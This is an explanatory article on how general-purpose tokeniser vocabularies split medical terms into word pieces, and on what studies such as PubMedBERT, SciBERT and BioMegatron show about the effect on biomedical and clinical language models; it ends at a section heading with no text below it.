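# Medical terms, general-purpose vocabularies and the reliability of language models on clinical text

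## How a language model splits medical words into pieces

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to classify, search or write text. Hospitals and researchers use such models on clinical text, which is the notes, letters and reports that staff write while caring for patients. A model might pick out every drug in a discharge letter, or match each diagnosis to an entry in a medical dictionary. Before the model processes the text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, and the model receives one list of numbers for each token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. The tokeniser can use only tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary.

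Most vocabularies come from general text such as Wikipedia, books and web pages, so common English words have their own entries. Many medical words do not, and the tokeniser breaks these into word pieces, tokens that are only part of a word and often have no medical meaning. Naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, becomes "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". Some researchers hold that a general vocabulary handicaps a medical model. Others answer that enough training on medical text makes up for this, and a few would drop fixed word pieces and build words from characters.

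### Why the vocabulary is fixed, and how one is built

Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts to help the model predict text, so a larger vocabulary makes the model larger. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google model that many of the older medical models are based on. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In the smaller of its two versions, each vector has 768 numbers, so the vocabulary accounts for about 23 million of the model's 110 million adjustable numbers. A list of 300,000 whole words would need about 230 million, twice as many as the entire model has, and would still lack the names of new drugs.

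Machine translation researchers had faced this problem earlier. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, pointed out that translation models typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while languages keep forming new words. A vocabulary of single characters could spell any word, but the sequences would be long, and a letter such as "l" carries far less meaning than a word such as "love", as the software company Hugging Face notes in its guide *Tokenization algorithms*. Word pieces are a compromise in which frequent words stay whole and rare words are split into parts that are in the vocabulary.

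Sennrich and colleagues split words into pieces using byte-pair encoding, a method they adapted from data compression. The program starts with a sample of text, breaks every word into characters, and adds those characters to the vocabulary. It then counts all adjacent pairs within words, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. It stops after a preset number of merges. Repeated merges join the parts of a frequent word into a single token but leave a rare word in several pieces.

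BERT uses a relative of this method, WordPiece, which ranks the pairs differently. It divides the frequency of a pair by the product of the frequencies of its two parts:

score(a, b) = frequency of ab ÷ (frequency of a × frequency of b)

Google never released its code for this step, so the formula in Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* is a best guess from the published literature. The same tutorial has a toy example in which the two rules choose different first merges. Suppose a text consists of "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The letter u occurs 36 times, g 20 times and s 5 times. The most common pair is u+g, with 20 occurrences, so byte-pair encoding merges it first. Under WordPiece the same pair scores only 20 ÷ (36 × 20), or 0.028, because u is in every word and has many neighbours. The pair g+s occurs just 5 times but scores 5 ÷ (20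 × 5), or 0.050, the highest of any pair, so WordPiece merges it first.

Both rules use only letter counts, with no information about what a string of letters means. The counts depend entirely on the sample of text, which for BERT was English Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

### Splitting naloxone, step by step

BERT's tokeniser does not use the merges once the vocabulary is built. It splits each word by longest match first, a procedure that *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) sets out precisely. The tokeniser finds the longest piece at the start of the word that is in the vocabulary, cuts it off, and repeats this on the rest until nothing is left. Pieces from inside a word carry a special mark, so "lo" in the middle of a word and "lo" at the beginning are separate entries with separate vectors.

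For naloxone the search runs as follows:

1. The tokeniser looks up "naloxone", "naloxon", "naloxo", "nalox", "nalo" and "nal". None has an entry. "Na" does, and becomes the first token.
2. "Loxone" remains. The lookups of "loxone", "loxon", "loxo" and "lox" fail, and "lo" succeeds.
3. "Xone" remains and has no entry. "Xon" has one.
4. "E" remains, and every single letter of the alphabet has an entry.

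The split comes from Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, who compared how several vocabularies treat common biomedical terms. A selection of their results for BERT:

| Term | BERT's tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes, insulin, lithium, leukemia | each whole | 1 |
| hypertension | hyper-tension | 2 |
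| clonidine | cl-oni-dine | 3 |
| naloxone | na-lo-xon-e | 4 |
| oropharyngeal | oro-pha-ryn-ge-al | 5 |
| chloramphenicol | ch-lor-amp-hen-ico-l | 6 |
| acetyltransferase | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e | 7 |

Acetyltransferase is an enzyme that moves an acetyl group from one molecule to another. A biochemist would cut the word into "acetyl", "transfer" and "-ase". The tokeniser cuts at neither of those joins. Its piece "lt" spans the first and "eras" spans the second. Diabetes and insulin, in the top row of the table, are medical words too, but they stay whole because they are common in general text. Words are split because they are rare in the sample, so medical words are affected only to the extent that they are rare there.

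Capital letters can also change how a word is split. Some versions of BERT convert all text to lower case and others keep the capitals. The two kinds have different vocabularies, so they may split the same word differently.

### A split word is not an unknown word

Older systems with whole-word vocabularies replaced every missing word with the same "unknown" marker, so naloxone and chloramphenicol became indistinguishable if both were missing. Word pieces largely solve this problem. BERT's tokeniser uses the unknown marker only when part of a word matches nothing in its vocabulary, which happens with unusual symbols but hardly ever with drug names in ordinary letters. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, used a byte-level form of byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the computer's basic unit of storage. Because all text consists of bytes, such a tokeniser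 never needs an unknown marker.

The model receives the whole of "naloxone", but as four vectors instead of one. It receives "diabetes" as a single vector, which training has adjusted at every occurrence of that word. The vectors for "na", "lo", "xon" and "e" are also used in many other words, so none of them can represent the drug by itself and the model has to combine them.

BERT and its successors can combine information from the pieces of a word through a process called attention. In each layer, the model computes a new vector for every token by mixing in the vectors of the other tokens, with weights that depend on the token in question. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "xon" can hold information about the three pieces around it and the rest of the sentence. Defenders and critics of general vocabularies disagree mainly about whether training on medical text teaches a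 model to combine the pieces well enough.

### Greek and Latin parts

Medical terms seem at first well suited to being split into word pieces. Sennrich and colleagues hoped that a model could handle an unfamiliar compound through its familiar parts, and medical terms are compounds by design. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, describe how these terms are built. "Nephr-" refers to the kidney, "-pathy" to disease and "-ectomy" to surgical removal. An "o" usually joins two parts when the second begins with a consonant, as in "nephr-o-pathy", but tends to drop out when the second begins with a vowel, as in "nephr-ectomy". Medical students learn such parts and rules so that they can work out terms they have never met.

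BERT's tokeniser splits nephropathy into ne-ph-rop-athy and nephrectomy into ne-ph-re-ct-omy, so neither keeps the shared element "nephr" as a single piece. This is partly because the tokeniser takes the longest match first. *MedEIR* (Selvadurai, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) lists the tokens that the general-purpose tokeniser of Jina, a text-search model, produces for three diseases with the same ending. Neuropathy becomes ne-uro-pathy and retinopathy becomes re-tino-pathy, so the vocabulary evidently contains "pathy". Nephropathy nevertheless becomes ne-ph-rop-athy, as in BERT, because the longest match after "ph" is "rop", which uses up the p that "pathy" needs.

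Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested how well tokenisers split biomedical words into meaningful parts, using several thousand words that came with a reference division. They scored each tokeniser by F1, a measure common in this field, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the proposed parts that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct parts that the tokeniser found. F1 is low whenever either of them is low. On a scale of 0 to 100, BERT's tokeniser scored 16.2.

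An in-domain vocabulary, one built from medical or biomedical text, did little better. PubMedBERT's tokeniser, whose vocabulary comes from biomedical research abstracts, scored 19.2. This is partly because it keeps frequent terms such as "nephropathy" whole, and unsplit words get no credit for their parts. It also splits rarer words in odd places, such as "neuroprotectant" into "neuroprot-ectant", which cuts through the middle of "protect". An in-domain vocabulary gives more medical words their own entry, but it does not make the remaining splits follow Greek and Latin word parts, because it is built by the same kind of counting.

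A language model may work well even if it doesn't split medical words where a doctor would. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of appendicitis, which BERT splits into app-end-icit-is, losing the ending "-itis", which means inflammation. The paper adds that this split is not necessarily bad, and that pieces from a medical lexicon might work less well.

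### Fertility: how many tokens per word

The usual measure of how heavily a tokeniser splits words is fertility, the average number of tokens it produces per word. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) uses fertility to compare languages and notes that the lowest possible value is 1, reached when the vocabulary contains every word in the text. The paper also measures the proportion of words that the tokeniser splits at all.

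Selvadurai and colleagues print every token of several short clinical sentences, including "Myocardial infarction necessitates immediate thrombolytic therapy", which means that a heart attack calls for clot-dissolving drugs at once. Jina's general tokeniser splits "myocardial" into my-oca-rdial, "infarction" into in-far-ction, "necessitates" into nec-ess-itate-s and "thrombolytic" into th-rom-bol-ytic. It leaves "immediate" and "therapy" whole. That makes 16 tokens for 6 words, a fertility of 2.7. After Selvadurai and colleagues added medical terms to Jina's vocabulary, the enlarged version produces 8 tokens, a fertility of 1.3. The only word it still splits is "necessitates", which is not a medical term.

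*Tokka-Bench* (2026), a survey of tokenisers across 100 languages, reports a fertility of 1.3 for English text with the tokeniser of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model. This allows only a rough comparison, because the tokeniser and the kind of text are both different. On that basis, the general tokeniser splits the clinical sentence into about twice as many pieces per word as a current tokeniser does with ordinary English, and the medical vocabulary brings the sentence back to the ordinary level.

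The sentence is an extreme case, from a table meant to show the new tokeniser's advantages. Across 5,000 research abstracts, the medical vocabulary used 30% fewer tokens, compared with 50% fewer in this example. Even so, the extra tokens limit how much text a model can process at once, whatever their effect on meaning. Many encoders of the BERT family accept at most 512 tokens at a time, which is about 390 words at a fertility of 1.3 and about 190 at 2.7. A long hospital letter has to be split into several parts or cut off at the end.

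Fertility doesn't measure whether a word's tokens are meaningful. The kidney condition nephrocalcinosis would count as four tokens if a tokeniser split it into its meaningful parts, nephr-o-calcin-osis. Naloxone gets the same count when it is split into four meaningless fragments.

### How a clinical model inherits a general vocabulary

BERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors that a further step can classify or label, and it does not write text. It is trained in two stages. During pretraining, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the surrounding text. During fine-tuning, a user continues the training on labelled examples of one task. This takes much less computation than pretraining, and Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour per task on a single specialised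 processor.

Word splitting interferes a little with the first stage. If the program hides only "xon" in "naloxone", the model can predict it from the visible pieces "na", "lo" and "e" without learning anything about when doctors give the drug. Gu and colleagues describe the standard remedy, whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together.

A team that wants a medical encoder can pretrain one from scratch, with random initial weights and any vocabulary it likes, or continue pretraining an existing model on medical text, normally with the old vocabulary. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) took the second route in *BioBERT*. They trained BERT further on research abstracts and full papers from PubMed and PubMed Central, two large collections of biomedical literature. They considered making a new vocabulary but kept BERT's, which let them reuse its weights and made the two models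 interchangeable in existing software. They also reasoned that the old pieces could still represent any new word, and that training would fit those pieces to biomedical use. Their example is immunoglobulin, which becomes I-mm-uno-g-lo-bul-in.

Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, continued training BERT and BioBERT on about two million hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They released the resulting models as Clinical BERT and Clinical BioBERT, though later papers often call either one ClinicalBERT. Both descend from BERT by continued pretraining, which changed the vectors but not the list of tokens, so they still split hospital notes into pieces that suit Wikipedia and books.

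Changing a model's vocabulary after pretraining takes a lot of further training because a new token has no trained vector. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* describes training BERT further on hospital notes from MIMIC-III. It considers taking word pieces from those notes but leaves the idea to future work. A fair comparison with the original pieces would have required repeating BERT's pretraining, on 3.3 billion words, with the new ones.

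BioBERT and ClinicalBERT were also pretrained on different kinds of text. Biomedical text here means edited research literature, such as journal abstracts. Clinical text comes from hospital wards, and many of the notes in MIMIC-III are semi-structured, with headings between passages of free prose. Gu and colleagues observed that models pretrained on clinical notes did poorly on biomedical tasks, at about the level of plain BERT. A finding about one kind of text therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other without testing.

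### Tasks, scores and the meanings of "reliable"

Two tasks recur in research on medical vocabularies because both depend directly on how a model represents medical terms. Named entity recognition means finding names in a text and labelling their type, such as "naloxone" as a drug and "pneumonia" as a disease. An encoder does this by labelling each token, so a word split into several pieces gives it several tokens that belong to one name. Entity linking, or concept normalisation, then matches each name to an entry in a reference work, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share an entry. The reference work is often the Unified Medical Language System, which holds about 15 million medical phrases.

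Researchers usually score entity recognition by F1 over whole names. In the strict version that Alsentzer and colleagues used, a name counts as correct only if its boundaries and label both match the reference exactly. A model that marks only "infarction" where the reference has "myocardial infarction" earns no credit. Suppose a note contains 10 drug names, and a model marks 8 stretches of text as drugs, 6 of them exactly right. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the usual 0–100 scale.

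These scores are averages over one collection of text, but people can mean more than average accuracy when they call a model reliable. They may mean stability, which is when the answer stays the same despite a misspelling or a changed capital letter that doesn't alter the meaning. Researchers test for this with perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to the input. People may also mean accuracy in new places, such as a hospital whose notes the model has never processed. The difference between the text a model learned from and the text it is used on is called distribution shift, and a model with good average accuracy can still fail under it.

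Alsentzer and colleagues found that Clinical BERT beat plain BERT, 80.8% to 77.6%, on a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another. But on a 2006 test of finding patients' names and other identifying details in notes, Clinical BERT had an F1 of 91.5, compared with 93.9 for BERT. They attributed the lower score to the training notes from MIMIC-III, which replace real names with standard markers, while the test notes contained realistic invented names. They did not test this explanation, and it may be incomplete, since the version of Clinical BERT that started from BioBERT scored 94.7, almost the same as BioBERT's 94.8. The vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause, because Clinical BERT inherited its vocabulary from BERT.

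## The case that a general vocabulary handicaps medical models

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research made the most detailed case against general vocabularies. When they began, nearly all biomedical encoders, including BioBERT, were versions of BERT with further training, so they split words as BERT does. The team argued that biomedicine has enough text of its own to train a model without starting from BERT. They trained one, PubMedBERT, from scratch with a biomedical vocabulary.

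### How a borrowed vocabulary could do harm

According to Gu and colleagues, a general vocabulary uses up some of a model's limited parameters and training on putting word fragments back together. BERT's vocabulary splits naloxone into four pieces, which the early layers have to reassemble, and they have to do the same for thousands of other drugs, genes and diseases. If naloxone has its own token, the early layers can immediately start relating the drug to the rest of the sentence.

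Gu and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences that BioBERT got wrong and PubMedBERT got right. In one, the task was to find the gene name "epithelial-restricted with serine box". BioBERT's tokeniser broke up the relevant words, while PubMedBERT had fewer fragments to combine and found the name. Because these are two chosen examples, they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its effect.

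Splitting medical terms into fragments also makes the input longer. Across 13 datasets, the in-domain vocabulary shortened the average input by 15% to 28%. The average input about drug interactions fell from 106 tokens to 76. Attention relates every token to every other, so the number of token pairs in such an input fell by about half, from roughly 11,200 to 5,800.

Continued pretraining fixes neither problem, because the model keeps its old vocabulary. After further training on 4.5 billion words of PubMed text, BioBERT still splits "naloxone" the way BERT does. Gu and colleagues add that starting from a general model may itself do harm. Training improves a model in small steps, so one that starts with weights fitted to Wikipedia and books may settle on a worse solution than one that starts with random weights.

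Researchers usually start from a general model because their own field has too little text to train one. That reason is weak in biomedicine, where PubMed holds more than 30 million abstracts and adds over a million a year. In a blog post about the work, Gu and colleagues limited their case for training from scratch to specialised fields with abundant text. They wrote that a search engine needs a general model because it has to deal with any subject.

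SciBERT, an earlier BERT-type model, falls between the two approaches. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) built its vocabulary from scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical and 18% from computer science. Only 42% of its tokens are also in BERT's vocabulary. Of the 17 common biomedical terms that Gu and colleagues compared, BERT's vocabulary keeps 6 whole, SciBERT's 10 and PubMedBERT's all 17. SciBERT's tokeniser splits acetyltransferase into acetyl-transferase, as a biochemist would, but breaks naloxone into nal-oxo-ne.

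The argument is still used. *MedicalBERT* (2025) adopted a vocabulary built from PubMed text, citing earlier work that had found domain-specific vocabularies better. But it started from BERT's weights, so it had to match the new tokens to BERT's existing vectors.

### PubMedBERT and its benchmark

PubMedBERT has the same structure and vocabulary size as the smaller version of BERT. Gu and colleagues built its lower-case vocabulary from 14 million PubMed abstracts (3.2 billion words), excluding those shorter than 128 words. They then trained the model on the same abstracts from random weights, with whole-word masking, for about five days on 16 graphics processors.

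They also tried to match the computation used to train BioBERT. PubMedBERT processed 62,500 batches of 8,192 passages, or 512 million passages in total. BioBERT also processed 512 million, in a million batches of 256 passages for the original BERT and another million such batches from PubMed.

To compare the models, Gu and colleagues assembled the Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark, or BLURB. It combines 13 existing datasets covering six types of task:

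- named entity recognition, with five datasets of drug, disease and gene names
- extraction of the patients, treatments and outcomes from reports of clinical trials
- relation extraction, which means deciding for example whether a sentence reports an interaction between two drugs, with three datasets
- sentence similarity
- document classification, by which features of cancer an abstract discusses
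- question answering, with two datasets

The BLURB score is the average of the six task averages. This keeps the five entity recognition datasets from dominating, but it gives a very small dataset a large weight if it is the only one for its task. All 13 datasets come from research literature. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out clinical notes because such notes differ so much from journal abstracts. A BLURB score is therefore not direct evidence of how well a model handles hospital text.

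| Model | Source of vocabulary | Pretraining text | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | Wikipedia and books | 76.11 |
| BlueBERT | as BERT | BERT's, then PubMed and hospital notes | 76.27 |
| RoBERTa | web pages | 160 gigabytes of general text | 76.46 |
| Clinical BioBERT | as BERT | BioBERT's, then hospital notes | 77.29 |
| SciBERT | scientific papers | scientific papers | 78.86 |
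| BioBERT | as BERT | BERT's, then PubMed | 80.34 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts | PubMed abstracts | 81.16 |

PubMedBERT came first, as the argument predicts, with a lead of 0.82 over BioBERT, the closest competitor. But four of the models in the table use BERT's vocabulary, in its lower-case or capitalised version, and their scores run from 76.11 to 80.34. A change of training text alone can therefore move the score by more than 4 points.

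More than half of PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT comes from sentence similarity, where PubMedBERT scored 92.30 and BioBERT 89.52 on a test set of 20 sentence pairs. BioBERT did slightly better on average in question answering. The two models also differ in their starting weights and in other details of training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lead is due to the vocabulary.

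### Where the gain comes from

Gu and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one feature of a system at a time to measure what each contributes. They trained some versions of PubMedBERT with BERT's vocabulary and others with the in-domain one. For each vocabulary, they used both whole-word masking and the older word-piece masking, which hides tokens one by one.

| Masking | General vocabulary | In-domain vocabulary | Difference |
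|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word | 79.96 | 81.16 | +1.20 |
| Word-piece | 79.16 | 79.62 | +0.46 |

The in-domain vocabulary scored higher both times. Because BLURB averages six task types, each type contributes one sixth of its own difference to the total. The results for the 13 datasets allow a calculation of where the larger gain, 1.20 points, comes from:

| Task type | General vocabulary | In-domain vocabulary | Difference | Contribution to the BLURB gain |
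|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 86.0 | 86.1 | +0.1 | 0.02 |
| Clinical trial details | 73.5 | 73.4 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Relation extraction | 80.6 | 81.2 | +0.6 | 0.10 |
| Sentence similarity | 91.8 | 92.3 | +0.5 | 0.08 |
| Document classification | 81.7 | 82.3 | +0.6 | 0.10 |
| Question answering | 66.2 | 71.7 | +5.5 | 0.92 |

About three quarters of the gain comes from question answering, specifically from one dataset, BioASQ. It consists of yes/no questions written by biomedical experts, each with a passage from a PubMed abstract. Accuracy on BioASQ rose from 76.41% to 87.56%, while accuracy on the other question-answering dataset, PubMedQA, barely changed, from 55.92% to 55.84%. BioASQ has 140 test questions, so the rise amounts to about 16 more correct answers. BioASQ counts for a twelfth of the BLURB score because it is one of two datasets in one of six task types, so its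 11.15-point rise added 0.93 points to the score.

Entity recognition gained about 0.1 point. This counts against the argument, since fragmented names should matter most when the task is to find drug and disease names. A name in seven pieces gives the model seven chances to put a boundary in the wrong place. The five test sets are also much larger than BioASQ, with about 1,000 to 8,700 names each. On one of them, a collection of disease names, the general vocabulary scored higher, at 88.53 against 87.82.

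The results with word-piece masking are even less favourable. With the in-domain vocabulary, scores were lower on all five entity recognition datasets, by about half a point on average. Scores for relation extraction and document classification also fell. But question answering scores rose by 3.7 points, which brought the overall difference to +0.46.

Whole-word masking added 0.80 points with the general vocabulary and 1.54 with the in-domain one. One would expect a larger gain with the general vocabulary, because the two kinds of masking differ only for words that the tokeniser splits, and BERT's general vocabulary splits more words. BioASQ again accounts for much of the 1.54-point gain, but entity recognition shows the same pattern, with gains of 0.15 and 0.73. The benefit of the in-domain vocabulary evidently depends on other training choices, and the simple account of wasted capacity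 does not explain how.

### Why question answering moves so much

Gu and colleagues regard shorter inputs as a significant advantage because they make learning easier. For BioASQ, their figures suggest a more specific cause, which is that shorter inputs lose less text to truncation, though this is an inference they did not test. They cut all question-answering inputs at 512 tokens. BioASQ inputs average 702 tokens with the general vocabulary and 541 with the in-domain one. An input of average length would therefore lose 190 tokens (27% of the text) with the general vocabulary and 29 tokens (5%) with the in-domain one. The passage follows the question, so the cut removes the end of the passage, which may contain the answer.

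The PubMedQA result is consistent with this explanation. Its inputs average 343 and 293 tokens under the two vocabularies, so most of them probably fit within the limit either way, and it showed no gain. BioBERT's result counts against the explanation, because the model has a general vocabulary and was subject to the same limit, yet it scored 84.14% on BioASQ, almost 8 points above the general-vocabulary model in the ablation. Truncation may account for part of the 11 points, but a model can evidently do well on the shortened passages.

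BioASQ scores also change a great deal when the vocabulary stays the same. Gu and colleagues trained several other versions of PubMedBERT with the in-domain vocabulary, all of which received exactly the same tokens:

| Version of PubMedBERT | BioASQ accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.56 |
| Full papers added, longer training | 87.20 |
| Full papers added | 83.43 |
| Small disturbances added to the input vectors in pretraining | 82.71 |
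| Half the training | 79.43 |
| General pretraining first | 79.00 |
| Word-piece masking | 78.51 |

The seven scores span 9 points, not much less than the 11 points that the vocabulary seems to add in the ablation, and the standard version has the highest. All seven scored above the general-vocabulary model's 76.41%, which is some evidence for a real advantage. For a score near 80% on 140 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 3.4 points, so that choice alone is unlikely to produce the whole 11-point gap. Gu and colleagues averaged ten fine-tuning runs for each of the smallest datasets, but this evens out only variation in fine-tuning, not variation between pretrained models.

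Later work by the same group confirmed that these tests are unstable. In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Tinn, Cheng and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to make fine-tuning more reliable on small datasets. BERT-type models normally receive a marker on each token showing whether it belongs to the question or the passage. When the researchers gave both parts the same marker during fine-tuning, PubMedBERT's score on PubMedQA rose from 55.84 to 63.92. Better fine-tuning raised its overall BLURB score from 81.16 to 82.75, a larger gain than the vocabulary produced in the ablation.

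Grouchy, Jain and colleagues (2020) gave a similar warning about BioASQ in *An Experimental Evaluation of Transformer-based Language Models in the Biomedical Domain*, where they tried to reproduce BioBERT. The dataset is so small that models easily overfit, meaning they fit the peculiarities of the training examples and do worse on new ones.

Tinn and colleagues nevertheless found evidence in favour of PubMedBERT when they fine-tuned larger versions of several models, with 24 layers instead of 12. The large BioBERT averaged 60.9 on question answering before special measures to steady its training, and the large PubMedBERT averaged 77.8. They suggested that the in-domain vocabulary and pretraining together made PubMedBERT more robust, meaning that fine-tuning on few examples works dependably, not that the model copes with misspelt input. A third large model had the same vocabulary and PubMed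 text as PubMedBERT but was pretrained to detect replaced words. It averaged only 67.6, so the vocabulary is not sufficient for this kind of robustness.

### Vocabulary or starting point?

The ablation has another weakness, which affects all six task types. Gu and colleagues trained the general-vocabulary version starting from BERT's weights, and the in-domain version from random weights. They had argued that both the starting point and the vocabulary matter, so the gain of 1.20 points could come from either.

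A cleaner test would train two models from scratch on PubMed, one with each vocabulary. Gu and colleagues instead trained a model with the in-domain vocabulary on Wikipedia and books first and then on PubMed, following BioBERT's sequence with the same amount of computation. It scored 80.03, slightly below BioBERT's 80.34, so the in-domain vocabulary brought no gain in the overall score when both models started on general text. With the in-domain vocabulary held fixed, starting on general text lowered the score by 1.13 points (from 81.16 to 80.03), about as much as the entire effect in the ablation. The general starting point could therefore account for the whole handicap.

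The scores for the separate datasets don't support such a firm conclusion. The model with the in-domain vocabulary did better than BioBERT on 10 of the 13. Its overall score was lower because it lost more than 5 points on each of the two question-answering datasets, which are the least stable in the benchmark. The picture changes if those two are left out and the other five task types are averaged:

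| Comparison | In-domain minus general vocabulary, all six task types | Without question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, whole-word masking | +1.20 | +0.34 |
| Ablation, word-piece masking | +0.46 | −0.19 |
| General pretraining first, against BioBERT | −0.31 | +0.68 |

Question answering inflates the apparent benefit of an in-domain vocabulary in the first two comparisons and hides a benefit in the third. When question answering is excluded, the differences range from −0.2 to +0.7 points. None of the three comparisons completely isolates the vocabulary, since a different team trained BioBERT. But they suggest that on research abstracts an in-domain vocabulary adds less than a point on tasks other than question answering, where scores shift by several points for other reasons.

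### SciBERT's earlier comparison

A year before PubMedBERT, Beltagy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the training text. They trained two versions of SciBERT on the same 1.14 million papers, one with its own scientific vocabulary and one with BERT's. The scientific vocabulary added an average of 0.60 points across all their datasets and 0.76 on the biomedical ones. SciBERT's total advantage over BERT on the biomedical tasks was 1.92 points, so the vocabulary seems to account for about two fifths of it. They suspected that most of the benefit came from the scientific text, which is consistent with the wide range of BLURB scores among models that share BERT's vocabulary.

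Their experiment has the same flaw as the PubMedBERT ablation. The versions with BERT's vocabulary started from BERT's weights, while those with the scientific vocabulary started from random weights. This difference could bias the result in either direction. Starting from BERT's weights may leave a model with unsuitable weights, as Gu and colleagues argued, or it may help by giving the model extra training. If it helps, the 0.76 figure understates the value of the scientific vocabulary.

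### A comparison under equal conditions

In *Re-train or Train from Scratch?*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2022) trained all their main models themselves with identical settings, rather than comparing models from different teams. They tested the models on both clinical and biomedical text. Their medical training text contained half a billion words of hospital notes from MIMIC-III and half a billion words of PubMed abstracts, and they built a medical vocabulary from the same collection.

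They first found that, in a sample of about a million words from the medical collection, some 13% were whole in the medical vocabulary but split by BERT's. Paracetamol is one token in the medical vocabulary and four in BERT's (para-ce-tam-ol). Choledocholithiasis, or stones in the bile duct, is split into two pieces by the medical vocabulary (choledoch-olithiasis) and seven by BERT's. Both vocabularies split borborygmi, the rumbling of the gut, with four pieces in the medical vocabulary and five in BERT's.

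El Boukkouri and colleagues then trained one model with BERT's vocabulary in the usual way, first on general text and then on medical text. They trained another from scratch on the medical text with the medical vocabulary. Since the first model had two rounds of training, they gave the second another round on the same medical text and tested it after each round. The clinical tasks were to find problems, treatments and tests in hospital notes, and to decide whether one clinical statement follows from another. The biomedical tasks were to identify interactions between chemicals and proteins, and between different drugs.

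| Model | Clinical concepts | Clinical inference | Chemicals and proteins | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General vocabulary, general then medical text | 89.00 | 84.91 | 72.29 | 78.82 |
| Medical vocabulary, one round of medical text | 88.80 | 83.54 | 71.30 | 79.40 |
| Medical vocabulary, two rounds of medical text | 89.20 | 84.32 | 72.97 | 80.11 |

With equal training, the medical model scored higher on three tasks, by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3 points, and 0.6 points lower on clinical inference. These are differences between average scores, and single fine-tuning runs typically varied by 0.2 to 1.1 points around those averages. After only one round of training, the medical model scored lower on three of the four tasks. The amount of training therefore mattered about as much as the choice between the two approaches, and a comparison that ignored it could have favoured either one.

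The vocabulary and the starting text change together here too, so the near tie could result from two effects that cancel out. El Boukkouri and colleagues also note that all their models may be undertrained, because they had only enough computing power for half the recommended number of steps. Their result is still evidence against a large handicap, particularly on the two clinical tasks, where the differences were smallest or went the other way. They concluded that continuing to pretrain BERT is preferable once cost is considered, because anyone can download BERT with its general training already done. They also mention, but did not test, an approach other researchers have used, which is to keep the existing model and add medical tokens to its vocabulary.

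### Does entity recognition benefit most?

In *BioMegatron*, Shin, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2020) trained larger BERT-type models on biomedical text and concluded that the vocabulary was the most critical factor for entity recognition. They measured how many tokens different vocabularies used per word in chemical and disease names. BERT's vocabulary used 3.0 tokens per word for chemicals and 2.4 for diseases. PubMedBERT's used 1.7 and 1.2, and the largest of the team's own biomedical vocabularies, with 50,000 tokens, used 1.5 and 1.1.

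Their scores only partly support the conclusion. On chemical names, a model with 345 million parameters and a biomedical vocabulary reached an F1 of 92.9, while a model more than twice its size with BERT's vocabulary reached 92.1. A biomedical vocabulary also gave the best score on one set of disease names, 88.5 against 87.9. On the other disease set, the larger model with BERT's vocabulary scored best, 87.8 against 87.1. The difference in size makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Shin and colleagues also found that the choice between labelling split names as a whole or piece by piece in the training data could change F1 by as much as 2 points, more than any of these gaps.

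Shin and colleagues found the reverse of PubMedBERT's result in question answering, where their models with biomedical vocabularies did much worse. They used BioASQ questions that ask for a fact instead of yes or no, and they first fine-tuned their models on a large set of questions about general text. They suggested that a biomedical vocabulary was poorly suited to that first step. An in-domain vocabulary can therefore be a poor match if part of the training uses ordinary English.

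*The Word and the Way* (He, Frei and Schmitt, 2026) avoids the problem of the starting point by training two German encoders from scratch on the same 13.5 gigabytes of medical text. One used the vocabulary of an existing general German model, and the other used a vocabulary built from the medical text. About two fifths of that text was American hospital notes that a language model had translated into German.

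On 500 cardiology discharge letters, the medical vocabulary raised F1 for finding drug information from 89.1 to 90.4. On a second set of hospital discharge summaries, it scored 84.7 for finding diagnoses, treatments and drugs. The paper gives two different scores for the general vocabulary on this set, 82.1 and 83.3, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On cancer treatment guidelines, which are edited text, both vocabularies scored 77.0. The gains on real hospital letters are larger than those in the PubMedBERT ablation. Among these studies, they best support the claim that a general vocabulary makes medical names harder to find, though splitting may do more harm in German, which forms long compound words, than in English.

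Scores were lower with the medical vocabulary on both of He and colleagues' classification tasks, by 0.9 points for assigning disease codes to summaries of animal experiments and by 2.4 points for assigning case reports to medical specialties. The second test set has only about 53 reports, and each score comes from a single fine-tuned model, so the losses are as uncertain as the gains.

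## The case that training repairs badly split words

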